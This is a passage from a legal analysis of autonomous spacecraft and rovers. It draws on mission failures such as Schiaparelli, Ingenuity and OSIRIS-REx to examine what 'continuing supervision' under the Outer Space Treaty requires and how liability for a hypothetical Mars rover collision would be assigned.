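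- **14:45:23** The parachute deploys, and the lander swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure. While the sensor signals the overload, the software assumes that the lander is turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In reality it is swinging back and forth. The estimate of which way the lander is facing ends up wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.
- **14:46:19** The radar switches on and measures the distance to the ground correctly.
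- **14:46:46** The radar and the other sensors have disagreed for more than five seconds. The software uses the radar data anyway, because the lander can't land without it.
- **14:46:49** The lander releases its parachute.
- **14:46:54** It turns off its thrusters after three seconds, at a height of about 3.7 km.
- **14:47:28** It hits the ground at about 150 m a second.

The software had calculated a height below the surface of Mars. In simplified form, the sum was:

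**Height = radar distance × cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical**

For a beam pointing straight down, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1, so height equals distance. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km gives a calculated height of −3.6 km. The software therefore acted as if the lander had reached the ground, releasing the parachute and turning off the thrusters.

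The onboard check had correctly found a contradiction. But its designers had assumed that any disagreement would be due to a radar error, so the software did not check its estimate of the lander's orientation for errors. The board believed that Schiaparelli might still have landed safely if it had used the radar to work out which way was down.

Nobody on Earth could have intervened. Signals took just under ten minutes to reach Earth, so by the time the first news of Schiaparelli's entry into the atmosphere could arrive, the lander had been in pieces for more than four minutes.

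The Ingenuity helicopter had even less time on 18 January 2024. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, its navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds after takeoff, the helicopter was down and had stopped transmitting.

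Investigators think navigation errors most likely left Ingenuity moving sideways when it landed on the slope of a sand ripple, making it pitch and roll so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped. Landing is a helicopter's closest equivalent to safe mode, but in this scenario it caused the damage.

### Backing away from an asteroid

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft could abandon its attempt to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020. As it descended, it compared new images with a stored catalogue of surface features to predict where it would touch. If that point was unsafe on a hazard map supplied by engineers, the spacecraft would back away by itself, according to NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking*. It carried enough gas for three sampling attempts, so an unnecessary retreat would probably have delayed sampling without ending the mission.

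OSIRIS-REx arrived within 1 m of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt, according to *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022). The team had tested the navigation in a rehearsal, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA asteroid explorer aces final rehearsal before sampling run* reports. The touchdown is good evidence that the navigation worked but weaker evidence that an abort would have worked, because the spacecraft never had to carry one out near the surface.

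People on Earth had spent nearly two years making this possible. They had designed the mission for a sampling site 25 m in radius, but when OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu in late 2018, the largest hazard-free sites were no more than 8 m in radius. The team had planned to navigate by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but judged it too risky on such rocky ground and switched to the image-matching method, which was still experimental (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*).

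The team also intervened after the touchdown. Two days later, images showed particles escaping from the collector because rocks had wedged its flap open. The team cancelled a braking burn and a spin to weigh the sample, which could have shaken more material loose, and stowed the collector early.

Ono and colleagues argue that future spacecraft in the outer Solar System will need to make many more decisions on board. Their proposed designs could reconfigure themselves in so many ways that people on Earth could not manage them through slow and interrupted contact. This argument is convincing for decisions needed within minutes, but less so for problems that leave months to think, such as Bennu's boulders.

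The table applies the decision-loop rule to these cases and to the loss of MAVEN.

| Event | One-way light time | Time in which help would have mattered | Intervention from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity digs itself in | 12 minutes | About 24 minutes | Possible, but late |
| Opportunity's escape | About 10 minutes | Weeks | Possible and useful |
| Schiaparelli's descent, after the parachute deployed | Just under 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Impossible |
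| Ingenuity's last landing | Nearly 20 minutes | 12 seconds | Impossible |
| OSIRIS-REx's final approach | 18 minutes | Minutes at most | Impossible, but the spacecraft could abort |
| OSIRIS-REx's leaking sample | 18 minutes | Days | Possible and useful |
| MAVEN's spin | About 20 minutes | Several hours | Possible in principle, but engineers learned of the spin too late |

### Choices made before the failure

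For a lawyer, the useful question about Schiaparelli is what people did before launch, since nobody could do anything during the descent. The board found four root causes:

- Engineers had underestimated how violently the lander would swing under its parachute. Their model left out changes in the parachute's open area, which the board thought could explain the swinging on their own.
- The sensor's overload signal lasted too long, and the software handled it badly.
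- The designers had not done enough to find out how the system would cope with faults. They had included no check that the height was above zero, for example.
- The project had managed its subcontractors poorly. Engineers believed the overload signal would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured or recorded its length when accepting the sensor.

Simulations before the flight had shown that the lander might rotate faster than 150 degrees a second, but nobody studied the worst case that could follow. The software behaved as its designers had specified. ESA, its main contractor and their suppliers each made some of the relevant decisions, which would complicate any attempt to blame one of them.

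Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the overload signal had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other causes. So a safe landing is poor evidence that an operator took proper care.

Ingenuity's designers planned for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. By its 72nd flight, the helicopter was among steep, almost featureless ripples, and its previous flight had ended in an emergency landing. The team knowingly accepted more risk because the helicopter had already far outlasted its original mission. Accepting that risk seems reasonable when the machine endangers only itself, but would be harder to defend near another operator's equipment.

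Investigators can nearly always find an earlier choice that, made differently, would have prevented an accident, but this doesn't show that the choice was careless. The Mars rover Opportunity had easily crossed dozens of similar ripples before the one that trapped it. Whether a choice counts as legal fault depends on what people could reasonably have known when they made it.

### What the investigators had to work with

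Schiaparelli sent data to the Trace Gas Orbiter throughout its descent, and by 23 November 2016 investigators had used that data to trace much of the failure (ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016)). The lander also stored data to send after landing, but that data never reached Earth. If the lander had relied on stored data alone, investigators could not have reconstructed the descent second by second.

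NASA made the mistake of not equipping Mars Polar Lander to transmit during its descent. The lander disappeared in December 1999, so investigators could conclude only that software had most probably mistaken a jolt in the landing legs for contact with the ground and turned off the engines too early.

Ingenuity's investigators had data from the flight but little from the crash itself. Images of the severe blade damage arrived six days later. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said there were no "black boxes or eyewitnesses" and that several explanations fit the data. SpaceNews quotes him blaming the featureless ground, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

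Who examines the data also matters. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* calls the inquiry independent and external, but the agency's Inspector General chaired it, and five of the 11 board members were current or former ESA staff. These ties don't seem to have softened the findings, which are blunt about the project's engineering and management. But outsiders can't check the findings against the full report, because ESA published only an abbreviated version.

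## Does "continuing supervision" require someone who can step in at once?

ESA's engineers could do nothing to help Schiaparelli once its descent had begun. If a company had owned the lander, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would have required a government to exercise "continuing supervision" over it during those minutes. The article doesn't explain what supervision involves, and lawyers disagree about whether a State can supervise a robot that nobody can stop.

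### The three duties in Article VI

The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, as the Outer Space Treaty's full title begins, gives States three duties in this article:

- They "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a non-governmental body carries them out.
- They are responsible "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity" with the treaty.
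- The "appropriate State" must give non-governmental bodies "authorization and continuing supervision" for what they do in space.

By its wording, the duty to authorise and supervise does not apply to a State's own missions. The United States is directly responsible for what NASA does with Perseverance, so a separate supervisor is unnecessary. For an organisation such as ESA, Article VI makes both the organisation and its participating States responsible for complying with the treaty.

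The supervision duty can apply to only part of a flight. When Intuitive Machines takes the three CADRE rovers to the Moon, the United States will have to authorise and supervise the company's lander. The duty won't cover the rovers because they belong to NASA, even though they will make more decisions for themselves than the lander does.

### A bargain over private companies

The article came out of a Cold War dispute about who could operate in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed reserving space activities for States. The United States wanted to allow companies too. AT&T's Telstar satellite relayed television across the Atlantic that July. Under the compromise, companies could operate in space, but States would be responsible for what they did there.

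In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), law professor Jack Wright Nelson describes the next step. He quotes Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, two NASA lawyers of the time, who wrote that the negotiators took Article VI almost word for word from the Soviet draft. The American delegate asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities". Nelson concludes that the Soviet view of the article matters most. That conclusion goes a little too far, because both governments had already accepted a 1963 United Nations declaration that contained nearly the same sentences, including "authorization and continuing supervision".

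Nelson cites the Soviet lawyers Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov for the Soviet view that a State could choose to let private companies into space, but other States should only have to deal with its government. That compromise addressed who could act in space and who would answer for it, but did not settle how fast a supervising State must be able to react.

### Which activities, and which State?

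Article VI doesn't define "national activities". Most lawyers follow Bin Cheng's reading, which *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) sets out. Treaties often require States to "assure" or "ensure" that private parties follow the rules, and such clauses usually require only a proper effort. Cheng thought Article VI had to mean more, because it uses the word "and" to join that duty to responsibility for the activities themselves. He added that if "national activities" covered only what a State did or directed, Article VI would not need to mention non-governmental bodies. He concluded that a State is responsible for any space activity it has legal authority to control, unless another State has a stronger claim to jurisdiction. On this reading, if a company breaks the treaty, its State has broken it too, however carefully it supervised the company.

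Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, reads the phrase as "activities of the nation", so a company's conduct would count only if general international law attributed it to the State, for instance because the State directed it. He criticises Cheng and others for not following the standard rules of treaty interpretation. But under his reading, many purely private missions would have no duty to conform to the treaty. Nelson thinks the two readings would usually lead to the same result, because a State cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the State to do. State practice seems to support Cheng's reading. New Zealand, for example, requires permits for some payloads launched from other countries.

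This disagreement matters less for supervision. The sentence on supervision covers "the activities of non-governmental entities" without the word "national", so even under Schmeichel's reading, a State must supervise private missions.

The treaty doesn't define the "appropriate State" that must supervise either. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) reports that most writers include at least the State with jurisdiction over the space object. That is easy to apply to a rover that one company builds, registers and operates in one country. It is harder to apply to a satellite whose operator is in one State, whose AI developer is in a second, and whose server and data centre are in two more, an example given by the institute's working group.

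### Does the software maker count?

*Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* (Wedenig and Nelson, 2024) discusses the position of the software developer's State. It notes that AI can operate distant spacecraft without the delays of control from Earth, so the people who write the software may have more influence over the robot's next move than anyone in the control room.

In a separate McGill University commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues that the developer's State is responsible under Article VI. He reasons that work on Earth can be a space activity if people direct it mainly and intentionally towards space, and that writing specialised software for spacecraft meets this test. The developer's State has jurisdiction over the developer, and he says only that State can effectively authorise and supervise the work.

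The institute's working group could not agree on which State is responsible. One member thought that the software developer's State could be, particularly where no other State can supervise maintenance and updates. Other members would hold the State that deploys and operates the spacecraft responsible. The group's report also includes the argument that software is a component, like a camera or a solar panel, and that making a component is not a space activity.

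Wedenig is probably wrong that no other State can supervise the software. A government with no power over a foreign developer can still forbid its own operator to fly software the operator hasn't tested. His test also doesn't cover Claude, which drafted two of Perseverance's routes, because Claude is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not develop mainly for space.

It may be more useful to ask whether the developer is still involved once the mission is under way. A company that keeps changing its navigation software while the rover is on Mars is helping to operate the rover, and its State has an activity to supervise, whereas one that sells finished software is in much the same position as a camera supplier.

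### Supervision as the power to intervene

The Belfer Center (2025) considers it politically unrealistic to negotiate new space treaties or amend the existing ones. The meaning of "continuing supervision" therefore depends on how States and lawyers interpret the current text.

One reading of "continuing supervision" requires the State to be able to intervene in practice. Supervision normally includes some power to correct, so a site supervisor who could watch the builders but never stop them would not really be supervising. Article VI also requires supervision to continue after authorisation, when the robot may already be on another world. If the State can't change what the robot does by then, it is hard to see what "continuing" adds.

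In *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty*, Long (2018) argues that the duty "strongly implies the necessity of human oversight or approval" for at least some decisions by a company's intelligent spacecraft. Martin and Freeland write that human intervention "will undoubtedly be required beyond the initial programming". In *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future*, Bratu and Freeland find that a smaller human role fits poorly with the duties to supervise and control.

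This reading makes practical sense. A government can cancel a company's licence in an afternoon, but a rover on Mars that has already received three sols of driving commands will keep following them unless someone sends a command to stop.

But none of these authors says how quickly a person must be able to act. Long refers only to "certain" decisions, and Martin and Freeland leave open which ones need ongoing oversight. A team that can send new commands the next morning can still intervene. Requiring someone who can step in at once would go further than any of these authors does.

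### Supervision as licensing, reports and sanctions

On another reading, the State supervises the company, and the company operates the robot. This fits what governments can do, since the company's staff, money and control room are all on Earth. Von der Dunk points out in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that a State can regulate what happens in space by regulating the people on its territory who press the buttons. An opinion article in SpaceNews compares private space activity to driving, which requires a licence that the state can revoke. On this reading, the State can supervise without having an official control the robot.

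The United Nations General Assembly supported much of this approach in 2013, when it adopted recommendations on national space laws. It gave on-site inspections and a general reporting requirement as examples of continuing supervision, and suggested suspending or revoking the authorisation as ways to enforce it. It did not recommend that anyone be able to take over the spacecraft. The recommendations are not binding, but they are the closest thing to a collective statement by States on what "continuing supervision" means.

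This reading could allow very little supervision, though. A State might license a rover, read one report a year and claim to have done its duty. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because police can pull over a driver who has lost a licence. Reports are also useful only to officials who can understand them, and von der Dunk doubts that governments will keep enough expertise to judge private operators, now that some companies can hire so many of the best engineers.

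### Supervision that varies with risk and distance

Under a third reading, a State's duty increases with the harm a robot could do and takes account of what is physically possible. Jimenez-Monroy (2009), in *The Case of Space Robotic Applications*, lists the time delay between operator and robot among the basic limits of working in space. The paper treats the general wording of the space treaties as an advantage because it lets lawyers adapt the rules to new technology.

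International law already has a standard of this kind, called due diligence. It is a duty of conduct rather than of result, so a State must make a proper effort but does not break the rule merely because the effort fails.

The most useful explanation comes from an advisory opinion on States that sponsor mining companies on the international seabed. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the opinion on 1 February 2011. Nauru, a small island State, had pushed for it because it was sponsoring a company and feared that it could not afford the liability if something went wrong. Under the law of the sea, sponsoring States must "ensure" that their companies follow the rules. The Chamber held that this duty requires a State "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to guarantee compliance in every case.

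This standard is demanding. The Chamber said that a State must have laws and administrative measures, which may include active supervision, and can't rely only on its contract with the company. It expected more care for riskier work, so mining requires more than prospecting. It also warned that measures that are adequate now may become inadequate as knowledge and technology improve. A State that licensed a rover in 2026 might therefore have to ask for better monitoring in 2036 if it had become available.

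In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a State's duty to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people involved, which depends partly on how far away the State is. But a State's distance from a robot on Mars, unlike its distance from someone else's atrocity, results from its own decision to let a company send the robot there.

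The strongest objection to a variable duty is that if it shrinks whenever intervention is impossible, an operator could escape supervision by going farther away or fitting a cheaper radio. The answer is to judge what is possible from authorisation onwards, not only during the emergency. A State cannot shorten the signal delay to Mars, but it can refuse a licence until the company has booked enough antenna time, tested the robot's responses to faults, and made sure the robot will transmit during its descent, which Mars Polar Lander did not do.

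Due diligence can be the standard for judging a State's supervision, but it doesn't cancel the other duties in Article VI. The Chamber was interpreting a different treaty, which does not make a State answer for every breach by a company it sponsors. If Cheng is right, Article VI does, so a State that supervised a private rover with great care would have met its supervision duty but would still be responsible if the rover broke the treaty. In a comment on Nelson's article, the law professor Márquez Carrasco suggests that due diligence could connect the rival readings of Article VI, since States would perform it by making companies exercise it too. Nelson welcomes the idea but doubts that it removes the disagreement.

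### Wording, purpose and practice

Lawyers interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in light of its purpose, and they also look at how States have applied it.

The treaty's wording is evidence against a duty to be able to step in at once. The English text uses "supervision" in Article VI and "control" in Article VIII, which suggests that the negotiators saw them as different. The treaty is equally authentic in five languages. The French text has *surveillance continue*, the Russian uses *nablyudenie*, which usually means observation, and the Spanish uses the verb *fiscalizar*, to inspect or oversee. These terms fit checking a robot's work more naturally than steering it. They also make it hard to argue that a licence alone is enough, because somebody has to keep watching.

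A gap in contact doesn't obviously stop supervision from being "continuing". An inspector who visits a factory every month supervises it continuously in the ordinary sense, even though the machines run between visits. The supervision would no longer be continuing if the inspector stopped coming or the factory's managers stopped answering questions.

The purpose of the article supports the same reading. If a State had to be able to intervene at once, no company could lawfully send a robot much beyond the Moon, but governments could still send identical robots because the supervision duty doesn't apply to their own missions. The United States would lose much of what it had gained in the bargain. A State that issued a licence and then stopped supervising would undermine the Soviet side of the bargain, since the other States were relying on a government to keep private operators within the treaty.

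State practice goes back decades but proves less than one might expect. Eight days after the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, the Soviet probe Venera 4 descended through Venus's atmosphere, when a signal took more than four minutes to reach Earth. The Soviet Union landed Mars 3 on Mars in 1971, and the United States landed two Viking spacecraft there in 1976. Nobody on Earth could have interrupted any of these descents in time. The two States that had done most to shape Article VI evidently saw nothing unlawful in such missions, and no other State seems to have objected.

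Those were all government missions, however, so although they show that autonomous robots are compatible with the treaty as a whole, they don't show how much supervision a private mission needs. Other countries' silence is also weak evidence that they agreed, since none of them had a spacecraft nearby that would have given them a reason to complain.

Private missions are a better test, but there have been few of them. Companies and non-profit groups have attempted Moon landings since 2019, and their onboard computers fly the final descent. In February 2025 the American company AstroForge, which had a US radio licence for the mission, launched a small spacecraft called Odin towards an asteroid and soon lost contact with it. No government appears to have treated the loss of contact as a breach of Article VI.

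Beresheet, the first of the private Moon landers, also shows that a live link doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The Israeli non-profit SpaceIL built it with Israel Aerospace Industries, and it crashed in April 2019 after its main engine stopped. In its preliminary findings, SpaceIL traced the failure to a command someone entered manually during the descent, which set off a chain of faults.

Overall, the reading in which the required supervision varies with risk fits best. It gives "continuing" some effect without making private exploration of Mars unlawful. The table compares what the three readings would mean for a company's rover there, assuming the strictest form of the power to intervene.

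| Situation | Someone must be able to step in at once | Licensing, reports and sanctions are enough | The duty varies with risk and what is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover drives far from any other mission | Unlawful, because of light time | Lawful with a licence and reports | Lawful within tested limits, with checks when contact allows |
| The rover approaches another State's lander | Unlawful | Lawful if the licence permits it | Probably lawful only if the rover stops at a safe distance and waits for approval |
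| Solar conjunction blocks commands for two weeks | Unlawful even if the rover is parked | Lawful | Lawful if the rover parks or keeps to low-risk work |
| The company halves its antenna time to save money | Unlawful, as before | Unlawful only if the licence sets a minimum | Possibly unlawful, since closer supervision was available |

Eurasia Review's October 2026 analysis, *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, comes close to this position. It argues that Article VI "does not demand continuous joystick control from Earth", but gives States a reason to explain how supervision can continue through predictable gaps in contact. It proposes that operators declare before launch which decisions a robot may take, and afterwards provide a record of what the robot did. The treaty doesn't spell out either step, but without something like them, a State would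 struggle to supervise a rover that is out of contact.

### What "control" means in Article VIII

Another argument that the law requires a power to intervene comes from Article VIII, under which the State that has a space object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object". Long reads this as an obligation to keep actual control, which a State might break by letting an intelligent spacecraft decide for itself.

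Opportunity has not answered a command since a dust storm cut it off in June 2018. If "control" in Article VIII meant physical command, the United States would have been in breach from that day or would have lost its rights over the rover, and nobody seems to believe either. The rest of the article covers ownership and the return of objects that come down in another country. Those provisions fit better with a rule about which State has authority over an object where no State has territory.

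The phrase "jurisdiction and control" had already appeared in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which required each State to exercise it over ships flying its flag in administrative, technical and social matters. States did this by keeping registers, inspecting ships and setting qualifications for officers. They did not steer the ships, which could be out of contact for long periods before radio. The comparison with robots isn't perfect, because a ship has a captain on board who can use judgement and later stand trial, while the people who answer for a robot's conduct are all on Earth.

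Von der Dunk treats Article VIII as letting a State extend its laws to objects on its registry, almost as if they were its territory. He thinks it matters most for spacecraft with people on board, since a State can usually govern a remotely operated spacecraft through its operators on the ground. On this view, "control" can still add to "jurisdiction" the right to command the robot, so that another State may not take over a rover or tow it away without permission, even after the rover has stopped working.

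Long acknowledges that relying on Article VIII has a weakness, because a State could avoid the duty by not registering its intelligent spacecraft. He says no rule requires registration. But the Registration Convention of 1975 requires its parties to register objects they launch into Earth orbit or beyond, so only States outside that convention or willing to break it could avoid the duty this way.

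The 1979 Moon Agreement, which also covers the other bodies of the Solar System except Earth, helps a little more. Article 14 largely repeats Article VI, but says that States must "ensure" that non-governmental entities "under their jurisdiction" act only under the authority and continuing supervision of the appropriate State. Cheng cited the reference to jurisdiction in support of his broad reading of national activities. The word "ensure" also makes the text similar to the one the Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted, and that similarity favours due diligence as the measure of supervision.

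But few States have accepted the agreement. Hanlon (2020), in *Of robots and law in space*, counted 18 parties in January 2019, not including the United States, Russia or China, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The agreement therefore can't bind the States that send most of the robots, though the General Assembly adopted its text without a vote, which gives it some value as evidence of what States thought in 1979.

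### Could a blackout be an excuse?

A State that failed to supervise a robot during a blackout might plead force majeure, a defence for States that could not have done what the law required. The 2001 articles on State responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, require an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the State's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the duty. It isn't enough that the duty has become harder or more expensive to perform. The defence also fails if the situation is due to the State's own conduct, or if the State has assumed the risk of it.

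Solar conjunction meets some of these conditions. Astronomers can predict it years ahead, so it is not unforeseen, but the Commission's wording also allows for an irresistible force, and no government can prevent a conjunction. Impossibility is harder to establish. If supervision means setting limits beforehand, making the rover park and checking its records afterwards, a State can do all of that despite two weeks without contact, so it has no failure to excuse.

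The defence would matter more if the law did require someone who could step in at once, because conjunction would then make performance impossible. But the State would have authorised the mission knowing that a conjunction was coming, so other States could say that it had assumed the risk or that the situation was due to its own decision. The State might reply that the Commission expected any assumption of risk to be unequivocal, and that a launch licence is not a promise to do the impossible. That reply seems weak when the blackout is already in the mission's calendar.

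A State has a better case if the blackout was unexpected. Suppose a meteoroid destroyed a healthy relay orbiter and left a company's rover with no way to report. The State could not have foreseen that particular event, and might have had no other way to learn what the rover was doing. Its plea would be less convincing if the company had relied on a single orbiter already short of fuel, since the State could have insisted on a backup or on a rover that stopped by itself when it lost contact.

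Even if the plea succeeded, it would excuse the State only while supervision remained impossible, and the State might still owe compensation. Once the signal returned, the State would have to resume supervision, starting with whatever the rover had done while out of contact.

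## Who pays when a robot causes damage and no person was deciding?

Suppose a rover regains contact after a blackout and its operators find that it has wrecked another State's lander. The rules on compensation for that damage are separate from the rules on supervision. A State can owe compensation even if it supervised the rover's owner carefully, and it can breach its duty to supervise even if no damage occurs.

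The rules on compensation are in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and, in more detail, in the Liability Convention of 1972. Both texts are in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008).

### The rules on damage

A State is liable for damage caused by a space object if that State launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. The Convention calls such a State a launching State. Neither text makes a company liable, so a victim's claim goes to a State even when the object is private. If several States launched an object together, the victim can demand full compensation from any one of them, and that State can then seek a share from the others.

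The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. The launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so it must pay however careful it was. If the damage happens anywhere else, to another State's space object or to people or property on board, the launching State pays only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of persons it is responsible for. A collision on Mars therefore comes under fault liability.

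Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, explains why liability is absolute on Earth but depends on fault in space by looking at who has accepted the risk. People on the ground have no part in spaceflight, whereas two States that both operate in space have taken on similar dangers. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, adds that victims on Earth might never have been able to prove fault, because the launching State was likely to hold most of the information about an accident. This reason for absolute liability applies at least as strongly on Mars, yet the Convention requires proof of fault there.

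The Convention doesn't define fault or set a standard of care. Li reports that the drafters left these out deliberately, because they thought accidents in space were unlikely and because arguing over a definition would have delayed the treaty.

States have done little since then to fill the gap. Li counted only one formal claim under the Convention by the end of November 2024. It concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the clean-up. In January 1979 it claimed C$6,041,174.70 to cover only the extra costs of the work. The Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay about C$3 million.

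Canada didn't have to prove fault because the debris fell on Earth, so the case gives no guidance on what fault means in space. The February 2009 collision between a disused Russian satellite and a working American one, Iridium 33, could have been a better test, but according to Li, no formal claim followed.

### A collision during solar conjunction

Suppose an Australian company has a rover on Mars. The company bought the launch from an American firm, and the rocket left from Florida. The rover is exploring the ground around a working lander owned by the Indian government.

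Solar conjunction will soon interrupt contact for two weeks, and the company doesn't want the rover to stand idle. It approves a plan that lets the rover drive anywhere within a marked area and relies on the rover's cameras and software to avoid obstacles. The Indian lander is inside that area. On the sixth day, the rover drives over one of the lander's solar panels, which lies almost flat and looks like smooth ground on the rover's height map. The lander loses power. The rover has done only what the plan allowed, and nobody on Earth finds out for another eight days.

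To claim compensation, India must first identify a launching State. The United States is one because the rocket left from its territory. Australia is one if it procured the launch, but lawyers disagree about whether a State procures a launch that one of its companies buys. If Australia registered the rover, that would probably settle the point, because the Registration Convention defines the State of registry as a launching State. If Australia isn't a launching State, India can claim only against the United States, which may have had no role in the rover's mission after launch.

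Even if the United States and Australia are both launching States, India might not be able to collect from the United States for the Australian company's fault. Article III of the Convention requires fault by the launching State or by persons for whom it is responsible, and the United States isn't obviously responsible for an Australian company. But Article V makes States that jointly launch an object liable for "any damage caused", which suggests that fault on Australia's side would be enough.

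The lander is a State's property, so breaking it counts as damage. India can claim the sum that would put it in the position it would have been in without the collision. That could be far less than the price of a new mission if the lander had only a year of useful life left. Li notes that writers disagree about whether a State can also recover indirect losses, which might include the measurements the lander would have made.

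The rover's wheels broke the panel, so the physical cause is simple. But Chatzipanagiotis points out that fault liability also requires India to connect somebody's fault to what the rover did, and the damage has to be a foreseeable result of that fault.

Proof would be harder to find. The rover's images and driving records are the best evidence, and the company holds them. The Convention doesn't oblige Australia to hand them over. An article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that fault claims in space fail partly because surveillance is too weak to establish what happened, and Mars is watched much less closely than Earth orbit. An orbiter's camera might still show wheel tracks leading to the broken panel. Those tracks would prove the collision, but they wouldn't show how the company had tested its software or why it chose that area.

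The claim itself would go through these stages:

1. India presents its claim through diplomatic channels. It doesn't have to try the Australian courts first.
2. The two governments negotiate. If they haven't settled within a year of India's notice that it has submitted its documents, either can ask for a Claims Commission.
3. India and Australia each appoint one member within two months and together choose a chairman within four. If they can't agree on one, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to choose, which may take two more months.
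4. The Commission decides within a year, unless it needs longer. Its decision is binding only if both States have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

If every stage took its full time, India would wait about two and a half years after submitting its documents for a decision, and Australia might be free to reject it.

India must also present the claim in time, normally within one year of the damage or of the identification of the liable launching State. If India didn't know about the damage or couldn't identify the State, the year starts when it learned those facts or when it could have learned them through due diligence, whichever came first.

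The two-week blackout therefore doesn't hurt India's claim, but a slow investigation might. When contact returns, India's engineers find only a silent lander and may suspect its battery. If they wait 14 months before asking for a picture from orbit, Australia could argue that a diligent operator would have looked much sooner. India doesn't have to know the full extent of the damage before it claims, because it can revise the sum later.

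If the lander belonged to an Indian company, only a State could bring the claim under the Convention, and it might decline to. The company could sue in the Australian courts instead, but India could not claim under the Convention for the same damage while that suit was under way.

An American company in that position might have no claim under the Convention, at least against the United States. The Convention doesn't cover damage to a launching State's own nationals, and the launch from Florida made the United States a launching State. Li warns that this exclusion will apply more often as more States take part in each launch.

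### Was anyone at fault?

The rover chose its own path, with no person on Earth making the decision. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021) argue in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law* that this lack of human control challenges the existing rules and could create a liability gap, in which a victim suffers damage but cannot establish that anyone is liable. According to a passage that Li quotes, they see no particular difficulty with absolute liability, so the problem lies with fault-based liability.

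Li thinks that looking for human error may become irrelevant once software makes its own decisions, and that a State might escape liability by arguing that it could not have breached any standard of care. Fault would be even harder to establish if several AI systems worked together, because investigators would have to decide whether it lay in the system that analysed the data or the one that acted on it. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, also finds a gap, using the example of a 2021 near-miss between Starlink and OneWeb satellites. But the satellites didn't collide, so the episode didn't test the liability rules.

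Chatzipanagiotis also concludes that nobody will be liable in some cases. He thinks that fault lies in what people did or failed to do in launching and operating the spacecraft, even when it chooses for itself, and doesn't require a human decision at the moment of damage. He would look for fault in the data used to train the software, its testing and updates, the warnings about its limits, the scope for human intervention, and how well the system copes with emergencies. He adds that the launching State would still be the one liable even if a country made an AI system a legal person.

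He finds a gap in causation. A system that learns for itself may do something nobody could have foreseen, so the damage may be too remote from any human mistake. That concern seems overstated for the Australian rover. The company couldn't predict the exact path, but it could foresee a collision because it had sent the rover to drive beside a lander. The concern is also weaker for current rovers than for software that rewrites itself, since engineers can reconstruct the choices of Perseverance's planner.

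India therefore has a good argument that the company was at fault before the blackout began. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to act with "due regard" for the interests of others, which Chatzipanagiotis treats as a guide to the care they owe. The company could have prevented the damage by parking the rover or by setting a keep-out zone around the lander, which would have closed off only a little ground.

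He also cautiously suggests a minimum standard, under which an operator would be at fault if a reasonable human in charge of a conventional spacecraft would most likely have avoided the damage. During solar conjunction, nobody on Earth can drive a rover on Mars, so a reasonable human in charge of a conventional rover would have parked it. Any collision caused by driving during the blackout would therefore count as fault. That seems fair when the rover is near someone else's lander, but it leaves little difference between fault liability and absolute liability.

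Some accidents would still involve no fault. Suppose the company had marked a keep-out zone and tested the rover thoroughly, but radiation unforeseeably damaged its memory and it drove into the lander. India would bear the loss, just as it would if people on Earth had been steering a rover on the Moon and an equally unforeseeable radio failure had caused the crash. The drafters accepted this result when they required fault for damage between spacecraft, so autonomy didn't create this gap.

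Overall, looking for fault in earlier decisions is more convincing than claiming a gap in liability. Martin and Freeland insist that accountability cannot move to a machine, and that principle would mean little if choosing the machine's limits didn't count as a human act. The case for a gap is strongest where software keeps changing after launch and a careful operator could not have anticipated the result.

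### Changing one fact at a time

**The rover left its approved area.** *Assessing the Liability Convention and the Indonesian Space Act* (Ardes and Nugraha, 2020) suggests that fault should at least cover a "deviation from the normal operation". The paper is about removing debris from orbit, but its definition would make India's case much easier, because India would only have to show where the rover had been.

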